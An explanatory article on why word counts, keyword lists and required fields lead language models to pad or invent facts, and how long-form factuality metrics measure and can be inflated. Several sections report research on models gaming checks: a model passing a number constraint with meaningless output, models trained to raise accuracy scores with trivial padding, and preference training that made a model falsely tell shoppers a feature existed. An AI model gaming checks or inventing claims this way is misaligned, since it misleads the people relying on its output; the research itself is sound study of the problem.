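# Length targets, keyword requirements and invented filler in AI-generated text

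## What do length and keyword requirements ask of a model, and what counts as filler?

People who commission text from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, often set a word count, list search terms that must appear, or supply a form to fill in. These are formal constraints, which concern the shape of a text and not its truth. When a request requires more material than the model has, the model must fill the remaining space with something other than known fact.

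A user might ask a model for an 800-word biography of a little-known judge that must contain ten keywords, including "appointment", "landmark ruling", "award" and "retirement". The model might know about 200 words' worth of facts, meaning that it reproduces them reliably when asked. The judge practised property law, sat on a regional court from 1998 to 2011, and wrote one ruling on water rights that newspapers covered. These facts run out about 600 words short of the 800-word length target, and nothing in the request marks that point.

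### Why the text continues after the facts run out

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the high-scoring tokens and adds it to the text used for the next step. The loop ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes experiments on the inner workings of the company's model Claude, training itself encourages a model to invent information because the model must always guess the next word. Unless a developer adds a search tool or a checker, no step in the loop compares the text with a record of facts.

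A model that produces one token at a time can still plan ahead. When Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet, the model had chosen "rabbit" to end the line before it began writing it. When the researchers suppressed that concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. A model may well build a sentence towards a required keyword in a similar way, although the experiment covered only rhymes.

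A model can still write fluently when it lacks the facts, because fluency and knowledge have different sources in the training text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns the patterns of a very large collection of writing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use learning theory to show that facts without repeated support in that collection, such as one-off details, lead to unavoidable errors, whereas recurring regularities such as grammar do not. Judges' biographies resemble one another, so the phrase "was appointed to the court in" appears many times in the collection, while a particular judge's year of appointment may appear once or never. The model can write the phrase correctly but must then supply a year it may not have learned.

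An earlier preprint by the same team, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the argument in more detail. It turns writing into a yes-or-no problem: is a given plausible statement valid? Any language model can serve as a classifier for this problem if one counts as "valid" every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output then has a lower bound:

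error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid statements ÷ plausible errors) − δ

The term δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and it tends to be small after pretraining. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The preprint attributes these errors to fitting the distribution of language, not to generating text token by token.

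Developers then train the model further, first on example answers and then on preferences. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers use its scores to adjust the language model. The language model therefore learns to produce what raters like, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

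An experiment with an older, small model suggests how large the effect can be. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a shop in which an AI assistant advised customers without being told whether a product had the feature they wanted. Llama-3-8b claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of these cases before preference training and in 84.5% afterwards. This is an extreme case, because the training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. Estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggested that it was no more confused about the facts after training, but that its statements matched its beliefs less closely.

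### Confabulation, atomic facts and abstention

In medicine, confabulation means false memories that fill gaps in a damaged memory, without intent to deceive. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) finds that language models do something functionally similar, but notes that the human failure occurs within a conscious system. In a model, confabulation means a specific, plausible claim produced without knowledge or evidence for it. Many papers use "hallucination", a wider term that also includes, for example, popular misconceptions that a model repeats from its training text.

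Some researchers define confabulation more narrowly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the term for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model may name the right protein variant on one run and a different one on the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* emphasizes that the model answers without the knowledge to support its answer. In that sense, a lucky guess at the judge's birthday is still a confabulation.

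Because a sentence can be partly true, researchers count such claims by splitting a text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. "The judge sat on the regional court from 1998 to 2011" contains three: that the judge sat on the court, that this began in 1998, and that it ended in 2011.

The alternative to confabulating is abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that knowledge or evidence is missing. Under the grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests this ability, both "I don't know" and a reply that points out what is wrong with the question count as abstention. A reply that carries out the instruction as written, without adequate caveats, does not. By this standard, a model can abstain without refusing the task. It could write its 200 words and add that it has no reliable information beyond them, though it would miss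 the length target.

Anthropic found a circuit in Claude, active by default, that leads it to respond that it has too little information. Familiar names trigger a competing signal that switches the circuit off, so Claude answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines those about the unknown "Michael Batkin". This can go wrong when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, which is close to its position when asked about a minor judge.

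In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten smaller open models, comparing each model's strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start a phrase such as "don't know". The margin between the two separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance, but it still favoured answering on an average of 27% of the unanswerable ones. Components that promote an answer build up their effect in the earlier layers of the network, while those that promote abstention act later and often too weakly. The researchers measured the margin only before the first token of the reply. A biography of the judge opens with facts the model has, so that measurement would miss the point a quarter of the way through the text where the model needs to abstain.

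### Which constraints can a model meet truthfully?

People who test models often use formal constraints because a short program can check them. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, drew up 25 types, including word counts, required keywords, exact numbers of bullet points and output in JSON, a standard format for structured data. One of their prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program checks only the word count, so a reply that named the wrong builder would still pass.

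Whether a model can comply without saying anything false depends on the constraint.

| Constraint | Example | Can a model that is short of facts comply truthfully? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | "At most 800 words" | Always, since a short text complies |
| Minimum length | "At least 800 words" | Yes, with filler that adds no false claim or a long account of what is unknown |
| Exact length | "Exactly 800 words" | By the same means, with no freedom to run over or stop early |
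| Number of items | "Five notable rulings" | Not if each item must be a separate real ruling and the model knows of one |
| Required keyword | "Use the word 'award'" | Nearly always, since the word can stand in a denial or a general remark |
| Required field | "Year of appointment" | Only if the form accepts an escape value such as "unknown" or null |

Required fields can be the strictest of these requirements. *ConInstruct* (2025), a set of test instructions, includes templates that require an answer to contain certain keys and a key's value to be a whole number above some threshold. If the year of appointment is such a field, "unknown" fails the check, so a model that doesn't know the year must either break the format or supply a number anyway. Allowing an escape value, an entry that stands for missing evidence, removes this dilemma with almost no drawback.

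Keyword requirements seem lenient by comparison, because a true sentence such as "No available source mentions an award" contains the required word. But a client who wants the page to attract people searching for award-winning judges is unlikely to be pleased with that sentence, so the pressure on the model may be greater than the wording of the requirement suggests. A word count restricts content the least, because any words will meet it.

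A model can also satisfy a constraint by giving up the content altogether. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered well, with a quality score of 9.33 out of 10 from AI judges. When the reply also had to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. Training that rewards a model for passing such checks can make this worse. In five configurations of small models, it raised the average score for meeting constraints from 27 to 45 out of 100, while average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The quality scores measure how well a reply answers the request and don't count invented facts separately.

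### Five kinds of filler

Filler is text that a model adds to satisfy a formal constraint rather than because the reader needs it. Identifying it requires some idea of how much text would have been enough. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) counts the characters in a reply beyond those of a minimal sufficient answer. If a model is asked for 800 words about a judge and can usefully report only 200 words' worth, the other 600 are excess.

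The simplest kind of filler is repetition, such as "As mentioned above, the judge served on the regional court, where this service lasted from 1998 to 2011." Repeating a true statement doesn't make it false. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) offer a workable test: a response is verbose if it can lose tokens and keep its meaning. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) observes that some repetition is useful, since technical terms often need repeating and a summary can help a reader.

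True generalities, such as "Judges play an important part in upholding the rule of law," add new sentences but no information about the subject. Much of this falls under Liang and colleagues' category of "empty rhetoric," which is fluent text without substance.

A digression carries information about something other than the subject. A biography of a judge might include the sentence "In many dry regions, rights to water depend on who first put it to use." This may be accurate and even interesting, but it is there because the model has more material on water law than on the judge.

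Vague claims that no one can check are closer to invention. For example, a model might write "Colleagues widely respected the judge's fairness and command of detail" without any evidence for it. The sentence names no colleague or occasion, so no one can refute it.

Filler that invents specifics is confabulation in the strict sense. An example is "In 2004 the judge received the state bar association's medal for judicial service," which gives a date, an awarding body and an honour, and also covers the keyword "award".

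Of the five kinds of filler, only invented specifics directly add false facts that a reader could look up. The other four are padding. They waste the reader's time, and vague praise may mislead, but a text can be mostly padding and contain no checkable error. Padding and confabulation are therefore different outcomes of the same pressure, so evidence that models pad under a length target does not by itself show that they invent facts.

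Readers seem to make this distinction more reliably than the finer ones. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes AI text poor. The resulting scheme separates factuality from density, relevance, repetition and verbosity. When professional copy-editors applied the labels to news articles and short answers, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.75 for factuality, 0.55 for density, 0.24 for relevance and 0.15 for structure, which includes repetition. Deciding where a digression begins is evidently partly a matter of taste.

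### The causal claim and its rivals

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a task close to the running example, but about a real judge. They had it write about Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge, in around 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words. They asked for a comprehensive and detailed text with only accurate information. The text contained more generalities as the target rose. The 200-word version credits Kakru with "integrity, legal acumen, and dedication to upholding the rule of law", and the longer ones add claims about judicial reforms and shorter backlogs.

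The versions also give conflicting dates. In the three shorter ones, Kakru joined the Jammu and Kashmir High Court in 1997. The 400-word version gives the date as March 7, 1994, and the 500-word version has a judicial career beginning on July 7, 2000. The researchers had the model take its top-scoring token at every step, so random sampling does not explain the changes. The prompts differed only in the number of words requested. The requested length has no bearing on when a judge took office, so the dates are arbitrary in the sense that defines confabulation in the narrower usage.

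The causal claim is that a formal constraint leads a model to state invented specifics that it would not have stated otherwise. For length, the proposed explanation is facts exhaustion, the idea that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first. The example of one judge, Kakru, cannot establish the claim and does not fit it neatly. Zhao and colleagues mark as false the 200-word version's statement that Kakru became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh in 2009. The 100-word and 500-word versions both give February 2010, so a longer text is not necessarily worse on every point.

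One rival explanation is that models get little-known judges wrong at any length, because the facts about them appear once or not at all in the training text. If so, length matters only to the extent that people ask for long texts on obscure subjects. The bound on birthday errors that Kalai and colleagues derived in 2025 has no term for answer length.

Another is a general habit of guessing. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The 2025 preprint compares the models to students who bluff in an exam because a guess can only help, writing "September 30" when they know only that it was "sometime in autumn". In the preprint's example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, only if it knew the date, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The answer needed five characters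 and the prompt allowed the model not to answer, so neither a length target nor a compulsory field can explain the errors.

The three explanations are compatible, and all of them probably apply to the 800-word biography. The judge is obscure, the model tends to guess, and a higher word count creates more occasions for guessing. Separating these effects requires a comparison that keeps the subject and the model the same and changes only the constraint, ideally with some runs that let the model say it lacks information. If the invented medal appears at 800 words but not at 200, the length target is partly responsible. If it appears at both lengths, the target did not cause that error.

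## How is the accuracy of long text measured, and can padding distort the score?

To find out whether inventions like the judge's medal are more common at 800 words than at 200, researchers count the false claims in each text by checking its atomic facts one at a time. The accuracy score depends on what they treat as a claim and how much text they expect, and padding can raise or lower it.

### From a biography to a percentage

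Take the sentence "In 2004 the judge received the bar association's medal, which a former governor presented." A language model first splits it into atomic facts: the judge received the medal, this happened in 2004, and a former governor presented it. No one can check "a former governor presented it" in isolation, so the model rewrites that fact to name the judge and the medal. Software then retrieves evidence from Wikipedia or a search engine, and a model judges whether the evidence supports each fact. The share of supported facts is the factual precision:

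P = S ÷ T

Here S is the number of supported facts and T is the total number of facts in the text. If the evidence supports the medal and the year but not the governor, precision is 67%.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used version of this procedure in *FActScore*. They had models write biographies, which consist mostly of specific claims that Wikipedia covers. A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers, so refusals do not count. Human annotators scored the ChatGPT of early 2023 at 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, at 71.5%. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a model to judge whether each fact is true. For each system, the best variant of this automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score.

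In 2024 Wei and colleagues released SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and LongFact, a set of prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. SAFE checks each fact against Google results instead of the Wikipedia page, running five searches per fact by default. It also adds the rewriting step and a relevance check that discards facts unrelated to the prompt.

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) changed the splitting step. FActScore and SAFE turn everything in a text into facts, including opinions and examples, whereas VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The model is also given neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "the film" with the film's title as it extracts a claim. Three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 choices. VeriScore is still slow. *VeriFastScore*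 (2025) reports that scoring an average response of 14 sentences takes about 60 model calls and searches, or roughly 100 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues built BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation) for their experiments on response length. It first checks each fact against a Wikipedia page. If a fact fails this check, a model rewrites it to stand alone and compares it with the top five results of one Google search. A fact that fails both checks counts as an error.

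To validate BAFE, three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 facts from 18 biographies, and their majority vote served as the correct answer.

| Method | Evidence | Agreement with annotators | Cost per response | Time per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.021 | 0.67 minutes |
| SAFE | Five Google searches per fact | 84.48% | $0.493 | 28.70 minutes |
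| BAFE | Wikipedia page, then one Google search | 89.31% | $0.067 | 7.17 minutes |

FActScore does badly here partly because the single page it checks against leaves out so much. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but that fact appears on the film's page, not on Flaherty's. SAFE's extra searches can also cause errors. SAFE rejected the correct statement that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, apparently because its searches kept returning the snippet "75 wins & 50 nominations".

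The low figure for FActScore and the two-point error Min and colleagues reported can both be right, because Min and colleagues compared average scores, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. Their annotators also relied on Wikipedia alone. Even BAFE disagreed with the annotators on about 84 of the 786 facts. The validation covered only biographies written by models from 2024 or earlier, so it gives little idea of how well BAFE works on other subjects.

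### What happens to vague sentences?

Scoring methods differ in how they treat vague praise, such as "Colleagues widely respected the judge's fairness", which matters because models often pad with it. FActScore breaks such praise into one or more atomic facts, which usually count as unsupported because the Wikipedia page contains nothing of the kind. Min and colleagues give the example of a claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities over the years, which their annotators marked as unsupported because his page did not mention any donations.

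SAFE also extracts such sentences. Song and colleagues' annotators found vague claims in its lists, such as "All My Sons has key themes", and trivial ones, such as "3.2 is a number". The relevance check can remove some of these, but it makes mistakes. When Song and colleagues ran it on 211 claims from five texts, it removed 11%, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant.

BAFE has no relevance check, so it counts vague praise as an error unless Wikipedia or Google supports it. Zhao and colleagues left the check out to save time and because they had not seen completely irrelevant statements in model responses. They acknowledge that BAFE suits texts in which every statement is verifiable.

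VeriScore's extractor should skip the sentence about the judge's fairness as opinion, so it should affect neither S nor T. But opinions are hard to separate from factual claims. For example, the extractor included a claim that a flawless field manoeuvre was due to a commander's "leadership and strategic acumen", and the search results did not support that claim.

A fall in precision can therefore have different causes. If a longer biography contains more vague praise but no more invented dates, its FActScore or BAFE precision will probably fall, while its VeriScore precision may stay the same. Determining whether a length target causes confabulation requires checking which claims failed.

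VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" whether search results contradict it or leave it undecided, so an unsupported claim may be true. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8% and left 42.2% undecided. The researchers then investigated 15 of the undecided claims by hand. A full web page confirmed one, a popular science article weakly contradicted another, and the other 13 stayed unresolved, two of them because they were too vague to check.

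Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with five versions they had trained using published methods for improving accuracy. When they rechecked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote at length. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its precision scores are more likely to be too low than too high. The problem is probably worst for obscure subjects like the judge, since true facts about them may not be online.

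### Does a longer answer score higher?

Precision doesn't measure what a text leaves out, so a biography that consists of one true sentence scores 100%. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with a method that used short answers cut its biographies to about one sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. It had the highest precision of the six models.

Wei and colleagues' answer was F1@K, which combines precision with a measure of factual recall. Strictly, recall requires a list of the facts that a good answer should contain. F1@K replaces the list with a number, K, and treats any answer with at least K supported facts as complete. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the definition of recall as:

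R = min(S ÷ K, 1)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Suppose answer A has 20 supported facts and 1 unsupported one, while the longer answer B has 40 and 10.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@64 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.89 |

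At K = 64, B scores much higher than A despite having ten times as many unsupported facts. At K = 20, both answers have full recall, and A scores higher because its precision is better. The ranking reverses at K = 24, so the choice of K determines whether B's extra material helps or hurts its score.

The formula also shows when a guess pays. As long as S is no larger than K, it simplifies to:

F1@K = 2S ÷ (T + K)

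While an answer has fewer than K supported facts, an additional claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported exceeds half the current score. For answer A at K = 64, that threshold is about 24%. If A gains 20 more claims and only 5 of them are right, its precision drops from 95% to 61%, yet its F1@64 rises slightly, from 0.471 to 0.476. This resembles the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in tests that give no credit for "I don't know". The incentive disappears once an answer has K supported facts, because any further unsupported claim lowers the score.

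K varies a great deal in practice. *FactAlign* (2024) reports F1@100, while *HalluLens* (2025) lists LongFact results for GPT-4 Turbo of 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the *HalluLens* comparison, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. According to *FactAlign*, SAFE's procedure adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to the prompt. A short answer ignores part of that instruction, so a low score is reasonable. The penalty would make less sense for a question that needs only a brief reply.

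VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models produce on each kind of prompt. In Song and colleagues' tests, this ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot conversations to 32 for LongFact. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many claims the other models make. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the group of models could shift the F1@K of identical responses by more than 0.1. The definition of K also differs between papers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main measure, sets K to the median number of supported claims instead.

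Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 16 sentences per response and averaged 56.0, while the November 2023 version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5. The researchers attribute the newer version's low score to its shorter responses, which reduced its recall.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects recall based on K because K is a poor estimate of how many claims a good answer needs. It reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, and adds a helpfulness test meant to catch correct but irrelevant answers. This avoids an arbitrary K, but readers have to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a longer answer.

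### Raising the score with true padding

Padding can raise precision as well. Suppose a biography of the judge contains 20 facts, of which 16 are supported, so its precision is 80%. Someone then adds 20 trivial truths, such as "The judge is a person" and "The judge worked in the law". Now 36 of 40 facts are supported and precision is 90%, although the four errors are still there. The distortion is larger in F1@64, which rises from 0.38 to 0.69, because the trivial truths also count towards K and so raise recall.

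Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that models can learn to raise their accuracy scores with padding. They trained small models to write biographies full of obvious facts, or to repeat the facts most likely to be true. Mistral-7B had a FActScore of 54.0% when it wrote normally, 83.0% with obvious facts and 78.0% with repetition. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with obvious facts. SAFE includes a relevance check, but obvious facts still raised Mistral-7B's score there from 61.7% to 84.8%.

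Their remedy, Core, is a filter that sits between the splitting and checking steps. If one fact implies another, Core keeps at most one of them. "The judge sat on a court" therefore cannot count alongside "The judge sat on a regional court". Core also gives each fact, c, a weight that reflects how informative it is:

w(c) = min over h of −log p(c | h)

Here h is any statement from a list of things true of almost everyone, such as "this person exists", and p(c | h) is a model's estimate of the probability of c given h. A fact that follows from the list has a probability close to 1 and a weight close to 0, so Core drops it. Core then selects the compatible set of remaining facts with the greatest total weight.

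Core cut the FActScore of the GPT-2 model that wrote obvious facts from 82.2% to 0.68%, but cut that of Mistral-7B's normal biographies only from 54.0% to 49.6%. Jiang and colleagues also falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies, then added obvious or repetitive sentences. With enough of these sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but never with Core. The filter relies on other models to judge whether one claim implies another, so it also makes errors.

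Digressions need a different test. The sentence about water rights in dry regions from the judge's biography is neither obvious nor repetitive, so it can pass both of Core's main tests. Jiang and colleagues therefore allow for an additional relevance judgement. Annotators in the human version of FActScore could label a fact irrelevant, which gave some protection against digressions, but the automatic version has no such label. In the human evaluation of ChatGPT, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", with refusals making up the rest. The published score of 58.3% equals 50.0 divided by the sum of those three figures, so irrelevant facts lowered the model's score.

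Amatya and colleagues found many digressions in text that no one had asked to be padded. For every model that wrote at length, about two fifths of the long responses contained what they call filler claims, which are supported but do not address the prompt. Removing claims that a model judged irrelevant lowered VeriScore precision by 4 to 7 points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for more general questions. These drops are upper limits, because the filter was right about only 55% of the removed claims on which the two human annotators agreed. Even so, the result conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' reason for leaving out a relevance check. The two teams studied different models and may also have used different standards for relevance, since a sentence can be loosely on topic without answering the question. A model trained using a factuality score can also raise that score by writing filler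 claims.

Padding can also hide an error in the one fact the reader wants. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) changed or removed only the key information in paragraph-length answers. For example, an answer about the number of planets might say nine instead of eight. For questions with a single answer, a false key fact lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%, and removing the key fact made almost no difference to the score.

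Their alternative, VITAL, has a model label the claims that are essential to the answer. Precision among these claims fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key fact was false. A stricter version flags an answer if any essential claim is unsupported. It flagged 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also 45.0% of the unaltered ones. The method works less well for biographies, where it is unclear whether a person's birthplace matters more than an award. *MAD-Fact* (2025) also weights claims by importance, so that minor true claims cannot easily outweigh a serious error.

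*Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the fixed K with a list of facts drawn from documents about the subject and measures how many of them the response covers. "The judge is a person" adds nothing to recall unless it is on the list. For a little-known judge, however, the documents may yield only a short list, and a response could lose credit for true facts that the search missed.

Some measures of informativeness reward invented facts. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs FActScore with a count of all atomic facts in a response, correct or not. An invented detail, such as a medal, would lower the factuality score but raise the informativeness score.

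When comparing texts of different lengths, the number of errors matters as well as their share. Suppose the 200-word biography contains 20 facts, 1 of them wrong, and the 800-word version contains 80 facts, 8 of them wrong. Precision falls only from 95% to 90%, but the longer text has eight times as many errors. If it repeats all the facts in the shorter one, 7 of its 60 additional facts are wrong, so the added material is only 88% precise. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of facts and the rate of refusals alongside precision, which makes such differences visible.

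## Does asking for more words lower factual precision, and why?

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's factual precision fell as they requested more words and kept everything else the same. Precision fell by only a few percentage points, but the number of false facts grew much faster. The researchers tested three explanations and settled on facts exhaustion. That explanation is plausible, although some of their evidence also fits others.

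### From 100 to 500 words

The experiment covered 183 people, from well known to obscure, and 140 other subjects such as the Hendra virus, the Boston Tea Party and the Palace of Versailles. GPT-4o wrote five texts on each, with targets of around 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words, and BAFE scored them.

| Subjects | Precision at 100 words | Precision at 500 words | Implied growth in false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
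| People | 94.5% | 90.5% | 8.6 times |
| Other subjects | 98.1% | 96.9% | 8.2 times |

The last column assumes that the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words. For biographies, the share of false facts rises from 5.5% to 9.5%, a factor of 1.73. With five times as many facts, the number of false facts would rise by a factor of 8.6. At 15 facts per 100 words, a short biography would contain 0.8 false facts on average and a long one 7.1, while true facts would rise from about 14 to 68. Errors would grow less if the longer texts contained fewer facts per 100 words, as padded texts might.

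The biographies reached 92.2% at 200 words, so more than half of the total drop came with the first doubling in length.

### Do early errors lead to later ones?

A model's earlier sentences are part of the input for its next one. If it names the wrong court for a judge, it may go on to describe rulings by that court. This is called error propagation, and it would lower factual precision in longer texts because an early error can lead to errors in more of the later sentences.

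Zhao and colleagues looked for it first in the order of the errors. They coded each atomic fact in a biography as 0 if supported and 1 if not, then calculated the autocorrelation, which measures whether errors tend to follow other errors at a given distance:

r(k) = Σ (x(t) − m)(x(t+k) − m) ÷ Σ (x(t) − m)²

Here x(t) is the code of the fact at position t, m is the share of errors in that text, and k is the lag, or distance, between the two facts. For neighbouring facts (k = 1), the coefficient was about 0.1 for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. At longer lags, it was close to zero for GPT-4o, and the other two models showed no clear correlation.

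Even the weak link between neighbouring facts may come from counting one mistake twice rather than from one error leading to another. Neighbouring facts often come from the same sentence, so if a biography gives an actor a role in a film he never appeared in, both the role and its date will fail the check.

Because the calculation subtracts each text's own error rate, it also cannot detect an early mistake that raises the error rate equally in everything after it. To test for this effect, the researchers ran a second experiment in which a model introduced a small error into the first sentence of each biography, such as changing a birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued from either the original or the falsified sentence.

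| Opening | First sentence | Second sentence | Everything after the first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08% | 92.01% | 90.79% |
| Falsified | 82.95% | 91.50% | 91.17% |

The falsified openings were 14 points less accurate, but the text that followed them was no less accurate. One altered sentence placed the radio presenter Mike Trivisonno in Cincinnati instead of Cleveland, and GPT-4o's next sentence contradicted it by placing his show in Cleveland. The continuation also left out a birth date that the original version had got wrong. Omissions like this may explain why precision was slightly higher after the falsified openings, since those continuations averaged 58.6 facts, compared with 60.4 for the originals.

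The result applies to small errors, because the researchers asked for ones that left the main point of the sentence intact, such as a changed place or date. If a model confused the judge with someone of the same name in its first sentence, much of the biography could describe the wrong person. The experiment does not measure how often that happens.

### Does a longer text make the next fact harder?

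Length might also lower accuracy when there are no earlier errors to pass on. The long-context hypothesis is that the model becomes less accurate simply because each sentence gives it more text to take into account.

To test it, Zhao and colleagues asked for biographies in two sections and scored only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career. The first section covered either early life or personal life and ranged from about 100 to 500 words. When it covered early life, the career section scored 92.50% after a short first section and 92.26% after one of about 400 words. When it covered personal life, the career section scored 92.49% after about 150 words and 92.79% after 450.

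The longer opening sections presumably contained more errors too, so the flat result is further evidence against error propagation. It also rules out a simple form of the length effect, in which the four-hundredth word of any text is less reliable than the hundredth. GPT-4o could write 400 words and then describe a person's career with no loss of accuracy. This test doesn't show whether the same holds after several thousand words.

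### Running out of reliable facts

Facts exhaustion is the hypothesis that longer texts use up the facts a model has learned best. The model can write a short text from those facts alone, but for a longer one it has to add details it has learned less well or not at all.

Suppose, for example, that a model can make thirty claims about a judge. Ten are each 98% likely to be right, ten are 90% likely and ten are 70% likely, and the model uses the most reliable ones first.

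| Facts used | Chance that each of the newest ten is right | Average precision of the text | Expected false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 90% | 94% | 1.2 |
| 30 | 70% | 86% | 4.2 |

The second column gives the marginal precision, the accuracy of the material just added. The third gives the average precision of the whole text, which FActScore or BAFE would report. The average falls more slowly because it includes the earlier, more accurate facts, even though the last ten facts contain three of the 4.2 expected errors.

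The order of the facts matters as much as the mixture. If the model used the same thirty facts in random order, the expected precision would be 86% at any length.

The example also implies that a text split between two topics should be more accurate than an equally long text on one. Suppose that early life and personal life each have a list of thirty facts like this one. Twenty facts about early life would average 94%, while ten from each topic would average 98%. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test, in which GPT-4o wrote either about 400 words on one topic or about 200 words on each of two topics. They pooled the results so that both conditions covered the same topics with the same total number of words, and they ran the paired topics in both orders.

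Covering two topics gave higher precision in every pairing. Precision rose from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life, which cut the share of false facts by about a sixth, and from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career. Responses in both conditions were about 400 words long, so total length cannot explain the gap.

A comparison across the experiments supports this. A general biography of about 500 words was 90.5% accurate, while texts of about 400 words restricted to early life or personal life averaged only 82.49%. The narrower request left GPT-4o fewer reliable facts to choose from. But the topics also differ. If career sections in the two-topic test were about as accurate as those in the long-context test, the early-life sections must have been only about 84% accurate at the same length. That gap of about eight points is larger than any effect of length in these experiments,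 so a word count may lower accuracy mainly by pushing the model into subjects on which it is less accurate.

### What the two-topic test leaves open

Adding a second topic also halved the length of each section. In one condition GPT-4o wrote 400 words on early life, and in the other it wrote two 200-word sections that probably shared many of the same facts. The test therefore shows that accuracy depends on the number of words per topic. Facts exhaustion predicts this, but so does any explanation in which accuracy falls toward the end of a section. For instance, a model might end every long section with general remarks, whether or not it had run out of facts.

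When asked in the test for 400 words on the early life of the actor Doug Sheehan, GPT-4o described the "vibrant and culturally rich environment of Southern California" and claimed that Sheehan had contact with the entertainment industry from a young age. BAFE penalises vague, unsupported filler like this, so part of the difference of two to three points could come from padding rather than from invented dates or awards. Zhao and colleagues describe the additions in longer texts as "speculative or filler content", which covers both.

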